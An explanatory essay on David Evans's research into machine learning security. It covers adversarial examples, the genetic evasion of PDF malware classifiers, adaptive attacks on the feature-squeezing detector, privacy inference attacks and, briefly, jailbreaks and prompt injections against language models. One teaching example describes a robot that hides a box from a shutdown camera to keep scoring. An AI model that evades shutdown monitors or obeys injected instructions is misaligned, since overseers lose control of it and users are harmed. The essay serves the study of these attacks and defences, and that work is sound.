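# David Evans on what machine learning security implies for AI safety

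## Who David Evans is and why he calls machine learning hard to trust

David Evans is a professor of computer science at the University of Virginia. He studies the security and privacy of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Security researchers study what an attacker could make a system do, as well as how it normally behaves. Evans has applied this approach to machine learning in talks, courses and essays since 2017. He argues that people should trust such systems only as far as tests against realistic attackers justify. His work is relevant to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because researchers there must decide how much evidence they need before anyone calls a system safe, though he seldom uses the field's vocabulary.

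Evans earned three degrees at MIT, including a doctorate, and has taught at the University of Virginia since autumn 1999, according to his home page. He leads the university's Security Research Group. As program co-chair of the 2010 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, he started the "Systematization of Knowledge" papers, which organize existing knowledge in a research area. He came to machine learning fairly late. The lectures from the 2000s listed in *David Evans' Talks* are about program analysis (searching software for flaws before attackers find them), wireless networks and the privacy of radio-frequency tags. Talks on secure computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data, begin in 2011. The first listed talk on attacking machine learning models is from February 2017.

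Someone who analyses an ordinary program, as in the older work, can compare the code with what its author meant it to do, but a trained model has no author in that sense.

### How a model learns and how an attacker can fool it

In a seminar for undergraduates from many subjects, Evans (2018), in *AI Control Problem*, began with the simplest case. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Engineers give it examples with known answers and look for the weights that make the average squared error, (1/n) Σ (prediction − answer)², as small as possible. A deep neural network stacks many layers of simple units and may have millions of weights, but the procedure is similar. The engineers choose a design, set the weights at random, measure the error (the "loss") and move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

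new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

They repeat this until the loss is low enough or, as Evans (2019) says in *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, until the funding runs out.

Nothing in this loop defines what a cat or a malicious file is. The loss rewards right answers on the training examples, and a lookup table would get all of those right but be useless on anything new. Engineers want a model that generalises, which they can expect only if the training data resemble the inputs it will later receive. An attacker chooses those inputs and has no reason to make them resemble the training data.

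An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model give a wrong output. The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after researchers add a faint, calculated pattern to it. Text can also be an adversarial example. In his 2019 course, Evans showed a film review, prepared by Hannah Chen, that a model rated positive with 99.22% confidence. Replacing one word with "movies" lowered the model's confidence to 91.06%, and replacing a different word with "researching" lowered it to 92.28%. With both replacements, the model rated the review negative with 73.33% confidence, though any human reader would still take it as praise.

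Whether such a trick matters depends on who could carry it out. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Evans (2019) divides a threat model, which describes an attacker, into the attacker's goals and capabilities, with capabilities covering information, actions and resources. The person who altered the film review, for instance, wanted a negative rating and could change two words. Evans took this approach from cryptography, where researchers state exactly what an attacker may see and compute and then prove theorems about that attacker. By that standard, he judged machine learning to be "pre-Shannon", a phrase he credits to the researcher Nicholas Carlini, meaning that it did not yet have the kind of formal foundation Claude Shannon gave cryptography in the 1940s.

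### The specification argument

In December 2018 Evans gave a lecture at the University of Maryland. According to the abstract, in University of Maryland's *Can Machine Learning Ever Be Trustworthy?* (2018), the talk would give reasons why "building trustworthy machine learning systems is inherently impossible". The main reason is that showing a program is correct requires a statement of what correct behaviour is. If we could specify precisely what the model should do, Evans told the audience, we would not need machine learning to do it. The best we can hope for is to verify certain properties, which means proving mathematically that a model has them for every input in a given range.

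He offered two such properties. The first is that two models give the same output on every input. The second is robustness, which means that for every input x in some set and every permitted alteration Δ, the model's output on x + Δ stays about the same as its output on x. Neither property depends on whether the outputs are correct. A model that labels every picture "cat" is robust in this sense, so a proof of robustness is useful only if the model is also accurate.

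The first step of the argument is weaker than it looks, because people can specify some tasks that they can't program. The rules of go let people check exactly who has won without understanding the play, but nobody could write down how to play well, so the strongest programs had to learn. Evans's own definition of AI concerns only programming: "making computers do things their programmers don't understand well enough to program explicitly" (Evans, 2018). He gave it to seminar students and invited them to argue for another. The argument does hold for recognising faces, translating a sentence or deciding whether a file is malicious, because nobody can state the right output for every possible input to these tasks. Many of the uses that worry people are of this kind.

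A partial specification can be exact even when a complete one is impossible. No one can completely define good medical advice, but "never reveal this patient's record" is a clear requirement, and a tester can search a model's outputs for the record. The difficulty is deciding what counts as revealing it. A check for the exact text will miss a paraphrase, while a ban on anything that would help a reader infer the contents is far harder to test. Even a long search through outputs doesn't prove that the model will never reveal the record.

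In the Maryland lecture, Evans described a partial specification that he and his colleagues did prove. They took a small network that recognizes handwritten digits and added a filter that turns each pixel black or white, and a detector that compares the model's answers with and without the filter. The attacker could change each pixel by up to a tenth of its range. They wanted to prove that no image altered within this limit could both get a wrong label and escape the detector. The method verified this for 970 of 1,000 test images. Of the other 30, the model mislabeled 13 before anyone altered them, and 17 were open to attack. (Evans's slide gives the error as 0.3%, but 30 failures in 1,000 is 3%.) Verification took about 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds without the filter.

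So "inherently impossible" is too strong. If nobody can specify a task, nobody can prove that a model does it correctly in general, but it is sometimes possible to prove that the model has some narrow property. One then has to ask whether that property is the one people care about. Limiting changes to a tenth of a pixel's range is mathematically convenient, but a forger with a pen would not stay within that limit. Evans acknowledged such problems on his last slide, where he listed "huge gaps": unrealistic threat models, verification techniques that worked only for tiny models, and experimental defences that others often broke quickly. All three describe the state of the research in 2018 rather than limits in principle.

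### Kinds of harm, and an arms race

In the same lecture, Evans sorted the risks of AI by people's intentions. Well-meaning developers and operators may lose control of their AI, or it may do harm by accident. As an example of an accident, he cited a company that apologized to a man and his family after its translation system misread something the man had posted. Malicious operators may build AI to do harm. Outsiders may also abuse a benign system, as they do with adversarial examples. Evans spent most of the first two days of the 2019 course on this last kind of risk. He also warned that whether something counts as malicious often depends on who is judging, and gave mass surveillance and pop-up advertisements as examples.

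Evans discussed AI out of control, the kind of harm closest to what alignment researchers study, mainly in his teaching. The University of Virginia's *Syllabus* (2018) for the undergraduate seminar lists Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book on how machines much cleverer than people might escape human control. In the October session, Evans had students defend or attack Bostrom's proposed remedies, such as confining the machine, limiting its abilities or choosing its motives. He also showed them a small game in which a robot earns 1 point for each box it pushes onto a black square and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera shuts the robot down once it has pushed one box, so the robot can score more by keeping the camera from seeing the first box. Evans did not draw the parallel on the slides, but a threat model fits this robot about as well as it fits a human attacker, because the robot has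 a goal, some information and a set of possible actions. The camera is a defence that fails if its designer assumed the robot would not look for a way round it.

Evans had used a different frame that August, when he opened the USENIX Workshop on Offensive Technologies (WOOT), a meeting for researchers who study attacks. In his abstract, in USENIX's *WOOT '18 Workshop Program* (2018), he presents the history of security as a series of arms races in which attackers and defenders both exploit each new technology, and promises to look at which side AI might favour. The abstract deserves little weight, because Evans admitted in UVA Security Research Group's *Mutually Assured Destruction and the Impending AI Apocalypse* (2018) that he had not managed to work out a talk to match the title and abstract.

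Evans was more definite three weeks later, in the first class of the seminar. He told the students that AI increases the number of potential victims, because attacks that were once worthwhile only against valuable targets become worthwhile against everyone. He said it also increases the number of potential attackers, because methods that only states could afford become available to anyone. His example was software that writes deceptive emails aimed at particular people. He quoted John Seymour, who called it slightly less effective than writing the emails by hand but "dramatically more efficient".

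By October, according to a magazine article by Chris Edwards that appears in UVA Security Research Group's *Archive for the 'Talks' Category* (2018), Evans was predicting a long arms race between attacks on learned models and countermeasures. His prediction follows fairly directly from the specification argument. Defenders who state a threat model precisely and prove something about it have a result that no new attack of the same kind can overturn, but without such a proof they know only how their defense performs against the attacks they have tried.

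### Advice to organisations

Evans put the case to a general audience in 2019, in Brink News' *AI Systems Are Complex and Fragile*. He named four risks.

The first is that a model may learn a pattern that has nothing to do with the task. Evans described a model that told wolves from dogs accurately but had learned only to recognise snow, because the training pictures with snow were all of wolves. He also described a detector of malicious PDF files that treated the presence of pages as a sign that a file was harmless, though an attacker can easily add pages. High accuracy on data similar to the training data does not reveal such a flaw, because the false pattern holds there too.

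The second risk is adversarial examples. Evans described physical ones as well as digital images. Researchers had printed colour patterns on spectacle frames that made face-recognition systems mistake the wearer for someone else.

Evans's third reason is bias. He says one company trained a system to pick job candidates using data about its current employees, and the system learned to prefer men because most of the résumés had come from men. Evans concluded that there is "no way to ensure the algorithms themselves are unbiased". The reply to the specification argument also applies here. Nobody can certify that a model is free of every bias, but an auditor can choose one measure, such as the share of qualified candidates who reach the interview, and compare women with men. The auditor then has to defend the choice of measure.

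The last risk is that a model reveals its training data. An outsider may be able to work out that a particular person's record was in a medical data set, or get a language model to repeat social security numbers from the emails it was trained on.

Evans concluded from all this that organisations should consider how a system can fail and limit the trust they place in it. He also advised them to check whether something simpler works as well before turning to deep learning. For the second point, he cited a model for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, which people suspected of racial bias. A rival model with three rules, using only age, sex and the number of previous offences, predicted equally well. The example strongly supports trying simple models for forecasts based on a few facts about a person, but it is weak evidence for tasks like reading X-rays, where no short list of rules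 comes close to deep learning. A simple model isn't necessarily fair, either. Many people would object to this one's use of a defendant's sex, but they can at least see what it uses, which is harder with a model that has millions of weights.

### How the claims look in 2026

The account of training is now the most dated part. In 2019 Evans described models that learn from correctly labelled examples and make one kind of prediction. The leading systems are now large language models, which developers train first on vast amounts of unlabelled text and which write software and operate other programs. Carlini (2022) joked that the new method was to take the last few things researchers understood about training and stop doing them. The advice to try simpler methods therefore applies to fewer tasks. It still makes sense for predicting loan defaults, but a set of three rules can't replace a system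 that drafts contracts.

Evans's line to students that "if it is explainable, its not ML" also looks too strong, partly because of his own group's work. In March 2025, according to UVA Security Research Group's *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, Evans spoke about work led by Hannah Cyberey on steering a language model by changing its internal representations. That would be impossible if nobody understood anything about how the model works inside, but the understanding is partial. UC San Diego's *Making Everyday AI Safe and Trustworthy* describes the research of Lily Weng, who holds that current methods for explaining AI decisions mostly highlight which parts of an input mattered and don't explain in depth how the model processes information.

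The warning about hostile inputs has held up better. Attackers now write instructions instead of altering pixels, and University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* lists prompt injections and jailbreak attempts, two ways of getting around a language model's safeguards, among the attacks that still succeed. Evans's complaint that the real threats are unclear also applies to models newer than the ones he was discussing. Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin–Madison made a similar point after ChatGPT's release, in a talk covered by WisBusiness' *UW expert warns of AI cyber threats, urges skepticism about defenses*. He said that attackers were probably already using AI tools, but that the field had no good way of knowing where the threats lay.

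## Realistic attackers and the testing of defences

In May 2018 Evans gave the keynote at the first Deep Learning and Security Workshop in San Francisco. Researchers were on course to publish more than 1,200 papers on adversarial examples that year, and he asked whether they had defined the problem properly. In the abstract, Evans (2018) called the prevailing definitions "unlikely to be the right ones".

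### Two definitions of an attack

Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, compared two definitions. Both begin with a seed x, which is an ordinary input, and an attacker who wants the model f to give the label t. Under the usual definition, which Evans named after the researcher Battista Biggio, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if and only if

f(x′) = t and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε

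Here Δ is a simple measure of distance and ε is a limit on it. For a picture, Δ might be the number of pixels that differ, the straight-line distance between the two lists of pixel values, or the largest change to any one pixel. The definition rests on an assumption that such a small change can't alter what the picture shows. The "oracle" definition drops the distance altogether:

f(x′) = t and B(x′) = B(x)

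B is the behaviour somebody cares about, and the oracle is whatever can determine it. For malware, the oracle runs the program, and for a photograph, it is a person looking at the image. Apart from B, x′ need not resemble x. Evans's oldest example was the Trojan horse, which the Trojans classified as a gift although it held an army.

Evans had three objections to the distance-based definition. One is that any model with a boundary between two labels has adversarial examples, because two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close. Researchers can easily meet this objection by starting only from real test images and counting how many have a boundary within ε. Evans himself listed a restriction to particular seeds as a remedy in the Maryland lecture that December.

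His complaint that ε is an unnatural limit on the attacker is more serious. Evans (2017) had already pointed out in a lecture in Saarbrücken that a malware writer can change a file a great deal without affecting what it does.

The remaining objection is that the definition values all adversarial examples equally. Evans showed that some take much less effort to find than others. One published attack sends queries to a model and uses only the confidence scores it returns. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it needed 60,378 queries per image on average, but only 15,795 for the 20 images that needed the fewest queries. An attacker with full access to the model needed 82 steps per image on average, but only 3.6 each for the easiest 20. Someone who needs to succeed on any 20 images will start with the easy ones. With a simple rule for guessing which those are, that attacker's total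 effort was 1.22 times the minimum, compared with 20 times when choosing at random. An average over all images can therefore make such an attack look much harder than it is.

Evans concluded that designers should base defences on a clear statement of the attacker's goals and capabilities, not on stopping a particular attack. He called this the second oldest principle in security. His example of ignoring it was the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that the German army went round in 1940.

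### Malicious files that pass as harmless

The oracle definition also suggests a way to attack, which is to search for any x′ that satisfies it. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, had done this against two programs that classify PDF files as harmless or malicious, neither of which is a deep network. PDFrate takes a vote among 1,000 decision trees, using features such as the number of fonts in the file. Hidost checks which of 6,087 structural paths the file contains. Its makers had designed it to resist evasion, and reported that what they considered the strongest conceivable attack of its kind raised the number of missed files from 28 to 30 in 5,000.

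A PDF file is a tree of objects. The search program made a population of 48 variants of a malicious file by deleting, replacing or adding to objects at random, with a one in ten chance of altering each, and took its spare parts from three harmless files. It then opened each variant in an old version of Adobe Reader inside an isolated virtual machine and checked whether the variant still tried to contact the same internet addresses. That check was the oracle. Variants that had lost the behaviour got the lowest possible score. For the others, when the target was PDFrate, the score was

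fitness(x′) = 0.5 − PDFrate's score for x′

PDFrate classifies a file as malicious when its score is above 0.5, so a variant with positive fitness has evaded it. The program selected promising variants, altered them again and repeated this for up to 20 generations. It also reused sequences of changes that had worked on earlier files.

All 500 malicious files in the test eventually got past both classifiers. On one desktop computer, the search took an average of 16 minutes per file against PDFrate and 5 minutes against Hidost. Inserting a single page object got 155 of the 500 files past PDFrate, and one other single-step change brought the total to 162. (Evans credits all 162 to the insertion in his slides, but the paper gives a more detailed count.) In one case, inserting pages lowered a file's score from 0.998 to 0.43, chiefly because the pages contained fonts. Malware authors seldom include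 text, so PDFrate had learned to treat a lack of fonts as a sign of malware.

Even before the attack, Hidost detected only 502 of the 1,384 malicious files that Xu and colleagues had prepared, all of which still worked in their test machine. Its developers had reported accuracy above 99.9% on their own data.

The experiment does favour the attacker in one way, since the program could request unlimited scores from a classifier that never changed. Evans considered the obvious countermeasures. Lowering PDFrate's threshold to 0.25 didn't stop the search from finding variants, and neither did hiding the score. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) describes an attack that needed only yes-or-no answers, using the number of changes needed to flip the verdict as a substitute score. The operator can also retrain the classifier on the files that got through, but Evans (2017), in *Shrinking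 and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces*, reported that one round of retraining made a newer version of Hidost flag 30% of the harmless files in a standard collection, and a second round raised that to 53%. Only 8 of its 6,987 features were robust, which left it little other basis for telling malicious files from harmless ones.

### Feature squeezing

The group's own defence took the small-perturbation definition at its word. If the attacker can make only small changes, the defender can coarsen the picture until those changes disappear. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, ran the model on the original picture and on "squeezed" copies, and treated a large disagreement as a sign of attack. One squeezer is the black-and-white filter of the Maryland lecture, or for colour photographs a milder version that keeps more shades. Another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours.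 The model's answer g(x) is a list of probabilities, one per label, and the detector computes

score(x) = the largest value, over all squeezers s, of ‖g(x) − g(s(x))‖₁

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences, which ranges from 0 to 2. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that no more than 5% of the genuine training images would exceed it.

Across a range of known attacks, the detector caught 98.2% of the successful adversarial examples on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and raised false alarms on about 4% of genuine images. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it caught about 85%. Evans's slides give a false alarm rate below 5% for ImageNet, but the paper, with a slightly different threshold, gives 85.9% detection and 8.3% false alarms. The detector did much worse than these averages against some attacks. The fast gradient sign method,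 one of the oldest and least computationally demanding, got past it more than half the time on ImageNet and about four times in five on CIFAR-10.

None of these attacks took the detector into account. Warren He and colleagues then wrote an adaptive attack, which searches for an image that minimises

misclassification term + c × Δ(x, x′) + k × score(x′)

The constants c and k set the relative weights of the terms. The last term steers the attack toward images on which the squeezed and unsqueezed answers agree. He's group reported that the attack always succeeded against one early configuration. When Xu and colleagues ran it on their final MNIST detector, which had a much lower threshold, it succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label would do, 44% when the target was the next digit up, and 24% when the target was the model's least likely label.

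Xu and colleagues replied that this attacker could change any pixel by any amount, and often produced images that people would find unrecognisable or suspicious. When they clipped each pixel's change to 0.3 of its range, the attack's success rate fell to 1% for any wrong label and to 0% for the two chosen labels. Part of this reply holds under either definition, because an image that nobody can read as a 7 doesn't show that the model misreads 7s. But 0.3 is a conventional limit of the kind Evans criticised in the keynote. Even if the limit is accepted, the test was weak, because clipping an image made without any limit is easier on the defence than searching for the best image within the limit.

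Outside researchers soon showed that strengthening existing attacks was enough to readily evade the combined detector with little visible distortion (*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, 2018).

When Xu and colleagues varied the cutoff between black and white at random, the adaptive attack's success rate fell from 68% to 17%. An attacker who planned for three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%, though with larger changes to the images. In 2017 Evans conjectured that for any distance-limited attack there is some squeezer that accurately detects it. By the keynote he had added "vacuous" to the conjecture's name. Even if the conjecture is true, the right squeezer may depend on the attack, and a real defender has to choose one before seeing the attack.

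### Impossibility theorems and proofs of robustness

As defences kept failing, some theorists suggested that nobody could build a robust classifier. Evans presented several of their results in the Maryland lecture, including one by Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues that depends on a property called concentration. In a concentrated space of n dimensions, if a set holds at least half of all inputs, at most a fraction k₁·exp(−k₂·b²·n) of inputs lie further than b from it, where k₁ and k₂ are constants. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.

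Suppose a model gets a fraction μ of inputs wrong and an attacker can move any input by up to b. If more than half of all inputs were safe from this attacker, every error would lie further than b from that safe half. Concentration would then allow at most k₁·exp(−k₂·b²·n) errors. So the attacker must succeed on at least half of all inputs once

b > √( ln(k₁/μ) / (k₂·n) )

This holds for any classifier, however it was trained. The threshold also shrinks as the number of input dimensions grows, becoming ten times smaller with a hundred times as many dimensions. Better accuracy raises the threshold only slightly. If k₁ is 1, cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million raises it by a factor of only about 1.7.

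The argument is weakest in assuming that photographs are concentrated in this way, since they are nothing like points spread evenly over a sphere. Evans, Mahloujifar and others later tried to measure their concentration by searching image collections for regions that contain a given share of the images but have few other images nearby. A classifier whose errors all fell in such a region could still be fairly robust. On standard collections, they found that concentration allowed more robustness than existing classifiers had achieved, so it could not fully explain those classifiers' failures. This removes one argument that robust classifiers are impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone can train a classifier whose errors all fall in such a region.

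For a given model and a given ε, a proof can show that no attack within the limit will change an input's label, as it did for most of the digits in the Maryland lecture. The usual method replaces the response of each unit in the network with straight lines that enclose it, then works out the worst output the enclosure allows. If that output still has the right label, no attack within the limit can succeed. The enclosure is larger than it needs to be, and the excess tends to build up from layer to layer, so the method may prove nothing about a large network even if it is robust. Evans's slides list a proven error of 4.38% for an earlier method without the black-and-white filter, so the 3% that his group's counts imply is a plausible improvement. Digits also suit this filter unusually well, because most of their pixels are already nearly black or nearly white. Xu and colleagues found that on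 CIFAR-10, a detector using only this filter caught 1.3% of successful attacks.

Evans compared this with older parts of security. He said a random guess succeeds with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ against good cryptography and 2⁻³² against good system security. For adversarial machine learning, he gave figures of 2⁻¹¹ and 2⁻⁶ (one chance in 64). Cryptographers require proofs and system security researchers commonly have them, but he called them rare in machine learning. The figures measure different things, so I read the comparison as being about each field's standards. How bad one chance in 64 is also depends on what happens to the attacker after a failed attempt. An attacker with a private copy of the model can try again, while one using an online service may lose the account. Xu and colleagues hoped to catch attackers during their failed attempts, but their detector flagged only 20% to 25% of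 these.

### Comparing attacks fairly

Testers need to know which attacks are strong, because surviving a weak one is little evidence that a defence works. Evans co-wrote a "systematization of knowledge" paper, *SoK* (2023), on black-box attacks, in which the attacker can query a model but can't see inside it. He and his colleagues reviewed 164 attacks and found that researchers made different assumptions about what the attacker knows. For example, they differed on whether the attacker sees a full list of confidence scores or only the top label, and on whether the attacker has data like the model's training data. Earlier surveys had ranked attacks by published results that came from incompatible settings.

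*SoK* instead grouped attacks by threat model and recommended comparing them by running time. Counting queries alone can mislead, because two attacks that send the same number of queries may need very different amounts of computation between queries.

### The case for small perturbations

Evans continued to use the definition he criticised. In his 2019 course, he called simple distance measures useful for theory and experiments but "not realistic", and told students to assume them for the time being, as most researchers did. This is reasonable because a fixed ε lets two groups test the same model against the same attacker and compare results. Also, a model that fails when an attacker may change each pixel only slightly will also fail against an attacker with more freedom.

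*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives another reason to test robustness, one that doesn't depend on attackers. Small changes to the input can reduce a model with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing, which suggests that it makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from people. Robustness therefore measures a kind of progress that accuracy doesn't measure.

These arguments justify studying small perturbations, but not calling a system secure because it withstands them, and many of the papers cited security as their motive. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) independently raised the same doubt that year in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, after what they described as a flurry of proposed defences. Evans's objection is strongest against such claims of security because, as with the PDF files, an attacker who wants to get malware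 past a filter doesn't care how many bytes have changed.

### Testing after the move to language models

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers moved on from small perturbations before solving them, and took up problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. The paper appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2026 under a blunter title, which states that the field is not making any progress on large language models.

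In Evans's terms, the field has moved towards the oracle definition. Someone trying to get round a language model's safeguards doesn't have to stay within a distance ε of a seed input. They can use any text that gets the model to produce something it should have refused. Xu and colleagues had an oracle they could run, but nobody has an equivalent for deciding whether an output is harmful, so researchers usually use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues point out that many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can also score almost perfectly without being effective, because both miss the same harmful outputs.

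Adaptive testing has also become harder. A program attacking an image classifier can follow the gradient to a strong attack, and usually does better than a person. But Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks on language models than programs do. A team therefore can't test its own defence just by running the best known attack, and surviving an automated attack is weak evidence that the defence works. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so one group may be unable to repeat another's test.

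"Not making any progress" is still a stronger claim than this argument supports. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved. The average matters to a company mainly worried about casual misuse, but it's little comfort if a single successful attack could do great harm. The paper's evidence is a set of case studies of why robustness is hard to measure. If it can't be measured reliably, nobody can show that it has stood still, so the evidence best supports the conclusion that researchers can't tell how much progress they have made.

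Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers seeking scientific understanding work on narrower problems that they can state formally. Some prompt injections come close to meeting this standard. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads while doing a task. The attacker's goal may be as concrete as making the model send an email its user never asked for. A tester can check whether the email was sent, much as Xu and colleagues checked whether a PDF file still contacted its server. Strong attacks are still hard to find because the attacker can write anything. Realistic test environments are also expensive to build, and many researchers simulate them and use another language model to judge the results.

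## What privacy leaks show about measuring risk

The attackers described so far want a model to give a wrong output. Others want to learn about its training data, a danger Evans mentioned to organisations in 2019. The success of these attacks should be easier to judge than that of attempts to get harmful text out of a language model, because a record was either in the training set or not, and whoever trained the model can check.

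In *When Models Learn Too Much* (2021), Evans returned to the danger that models learn more than their developers intended, and discussed how to measure it. In *On Leaky Models and Unintended Inferences* (December 2022), he added that an attacker might use a model to guess sensitive facts about people who were not in its training data, including facts unrelated to the model's task.

### Records, missing attributes and whole distributions

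In membership inference, an attacker who has a record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If everyone in the data has diabetes, learning that a person's record was included reveals that the person has diabetes. The simplest method is to check the model's loss on the record. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so an unusually low loss suggests that the model was trained on that record.

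In attribute inference, the attacker has most of a record and wants a missing field, such as the person's ethnicity. Statisticians have filled such gaps since the 1970s by using correlations between fields, a method called imputation that doesn't require access to a model. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) tested whether also having the model helps the attacker. On hospital records from Texas, always guessing the most common ethnicity was right 72% of the time, and so was imputation. The best of four attacks reached 74%, and the other three did worse than 72%. The successes reported earlier for attribute inference apparently came from imputation.

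Access to the model helped the attacker more when the attacker knew little about the population. Jayaraman and Evans had each method pick the 100 patients it rated most likely to be Hispanic. With 5,000 similar records, imputation was right about 62% of the time and an attack using the model's internal units was right about 64% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. With only 50 records, imputation fell to 24%, while the attack on the model was right 50% of the time. The attack also works on people outside the training set, so deleting someone's record doesn't protect them.

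Distribution inference is about the training data as a whole. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, give the example of a company's spam filter. An outsider who could tell from the filter that 80% of the company's emails were negative in tone, and not the usual 50%, might predict bad financial results. Suri and Evans define the attack as a game. A trainer secretly picks one of the two distributions, draws a training set from it and hands over the resulting model, and the attacker guesses which one it was. The attacker's advantage is

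|Pr(guess "80%" when the truth is 80%) − Pr(guess "80%" when the truth is 50%)|

which is 0 for random guessing. They knew of no defence in 2021. They also note that the attack is hard to tell apart from the purpose of machine learning, which is to capture statistics about a distribution. Somebody has to decide which statistics are secret, so the specification problem comes up here as well.

### Differential privacy and the leakage attacks detect

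Differential privacy is the standard formal guarantee. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε is the "privacy budget" and δ is a small allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, a budget of 0.1 means that one person's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. A budget of 10 lets the record make a result up to about 22,000 times as likely, so a result with one chance in 10,000 without the record could be almost certain with it. Engineers usually obtain the guarantee by limiting how far each example can move the weights in a training step and adding random noise to the step, with more noise for a smaller ε.

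In *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, Jayaraman and Evans (2019) compared the guarantee with what attackers could find out. They trained simple models and small neural networks on 10,000 pictures or shopping records, with privacy budgets (ε) from 0.01 to 1,000. They tested membership attacks on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, and measured leakage as the share of members flagged minus the share of non-members flagged. A theorem limits leakage to e^ε − 1, but leakage can't exceed 1 anyway, so the theorem rules out nothing once ε is above about 0.69. The neural networks trained on pictures became useful only at budgets above 100.

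Without noise, an attack on the picture network exposed 7,716 of the 10,000 members, and 94% of its positive answers were right, which implies a leakage of about 0.72. Noise with a privacy budget of 1,000 guaranteed practically no privacy, yet it reduced the leakage to 0.40. A simpler model trained on the same pictures leaked only 0.10 at that budget, but the noise contributed little to that low figure, because the attack did hardly any better without it.

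In the 2021 talk, Evans concluded that a substantive guarantee for a complex model takes so much noise that the model becomes useless, but that very little noise often seems enough to defeat the attacks. The word "often" matters because a leakage of 0.40 is not small. Jayaraman and Evans also warned that an attack gives only a lower bound on leakage, while a proof gives an upper bound. For the useful networks, the two bounds were so far apart that they were consistent with almost any amount of leakage from a better attack.

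Even a strong differential privacy guarantee covers only the effect of one record. It doesn't stop anyone from learning about the population and applying the result to an individual. Evans said in *Inference Risks for Machine Learning* that it bounds "some (but not all)" types of inference risk.

### Base rates

In the 2019 experiments, half of the attacker's candidates were members. Jayaraman and Evans chose this to study a high-risk case, but Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, with Evans as a co-author, called it unrealistic. In an epidemic, for instance, the members may be the patients admitted to a hospital and the non-members everyone else in the city. What matters to the attacker is how many positive answers are right:

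precision = TPR / (TPR + γ × FPR)

TPR is the share of members that the attack flags, FPR is the share of non-members it flags, and γ is the number of non-members per member. Suppose an attack flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members, and the attacker has 10,000 candidates.

| | Half are members | 1% are members |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 500 of 5,000 | 10 of 100 |
| Non-members flagged | 50 of 5,000 | 99 of 9,900 |
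| Flags that are right | 500 of 550 (91%) | 10 of 109 (9%) |

The leakage score is 0.09 in both columns, though someone whom the attack flags has much more to fear in the first.

Even when few of the candidate records are members, meaning they were used in training, an attacker can expose some of them by flagging only the clearest cases. Jayaraman and colleagues built an attack that adds slight noise to a record 100 times and counts how often the model's loss goes up. Noise usually raises the loss for members, because training tends to leave them near the bottom of a dip in the loss. The researchers combined this count with limits on the loss itself. On shopping records with ten non-members for every member, about 97% of the combined attack's most confident answers were right.

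### Membership inference on language models

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024), which Evans co-wrote, tested five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion weights. Its developers trained Pythia on the Pile, a public text collection with a separate test portion, so the researchers knew which texts the models had been trained on. The first attack used the model's loss on a text. The second subtracted the loss of a "reference" model, to allow for text that is easy to predict anyway. The third divided the loss by the text's compressed size, the fourth compared it with the loss on slightly altered copies, and the fifth used only the least likely words.

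The researchers scored each attack by its AUC, which is the chance that a random member looks more like a member than a random non-member does. Random guessing scores 0.5. For the largest model, the five attacks scored between 0.516 and 0.579 on Wikipedia articles and between 0.511 and 0.558 on the Pile as a whole. Computer code was the only category where any attack scored above 0.6, with a best score of 0.717.

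Duan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that developers train language models on enormous collections and go through them only about once, so a single text may leave little trace. In support of this, the researchers found that attacks on other models worked better the more often training had repeated the data. The second is that members and non-members overlap. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in a "new" Wikipedia article already appeared somewhere in the training data.

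The overlap also makes it unclear what membership means. If "Product launch in Q2, 2025" is in the training data, "Q2 2025 release" would be just as useful to a competitor. But when the researchers replaced a single token (a word or part of a word) in training texts with a random one, the loss attack classified every altered text as a non-member, even at a threshold loose enough to flag 10% of real non-members as members. An auditor relying on this attack would miss a leak of nearly the whole text. Whether a text counts as a member therefore depends on how membership is defined, even for whoever trained the model and can look up the training data.

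### When the two groups differ in something else

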